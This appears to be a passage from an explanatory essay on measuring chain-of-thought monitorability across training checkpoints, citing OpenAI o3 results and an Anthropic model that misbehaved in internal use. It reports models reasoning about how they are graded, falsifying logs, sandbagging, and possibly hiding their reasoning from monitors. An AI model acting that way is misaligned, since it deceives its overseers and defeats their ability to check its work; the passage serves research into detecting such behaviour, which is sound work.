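OpenAI has shown that comparing checkpoints is practical by measuring how often o3 reasoned about how it was being graded or overseen, before safety training and in the deployed model. In a test that tempts the model to falsify a log, the rate fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. In an impossible coding task, the rate of such reasoning fell only slightly, from 62.1% to 58.3%. In a test that gives the model a reason to underperform on purpose, it rose from 23.5% to 54.5%.

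The researchers can't yet tell whether the model in the log test began to behave well for better reasons or stopped writing its reasons down. The comparison doesn't isolate spillover either, because o3's safety training included fine-tuning directly on examples of reasoning. To isolate spillover, a developer would need checkpoints from before and after a training stage in which the reward ignored the chain of thought. The developer could confirm that it did with Redwood's test, which involves changing the reasoning and checking whether the reward changes.

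The developer would also have to publish how much of that stage rewarded style, safety or other properties of the output besides correctness. If spillover is the cause, a run with more of these rewards should change the reasoning more. Without this figure, a small change could mean either that spillover is weak or that the stage included few of these rewards.

Developers should run the same monitorability test on every checkpoint, since a change in the prompt or the monitor could look like a change in the model. OpenAI has released much of its own suite of suitable tests for other developers, and has added results to the system cards for o3, GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Those results compare finished models that differ in many ways, but the explanations in the table differ on what happened between one stage of training and the next.

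Anthropic could also look for desirable spillover. After Mythos Preview misbehaved in early internal use, Anthropic added training tasks that start after the model has done something wrong and teach it to admit this. If output rewards spill over into the reasoning, the chain of thought should also be more candid in checkpoints from after this training than in those from before it.
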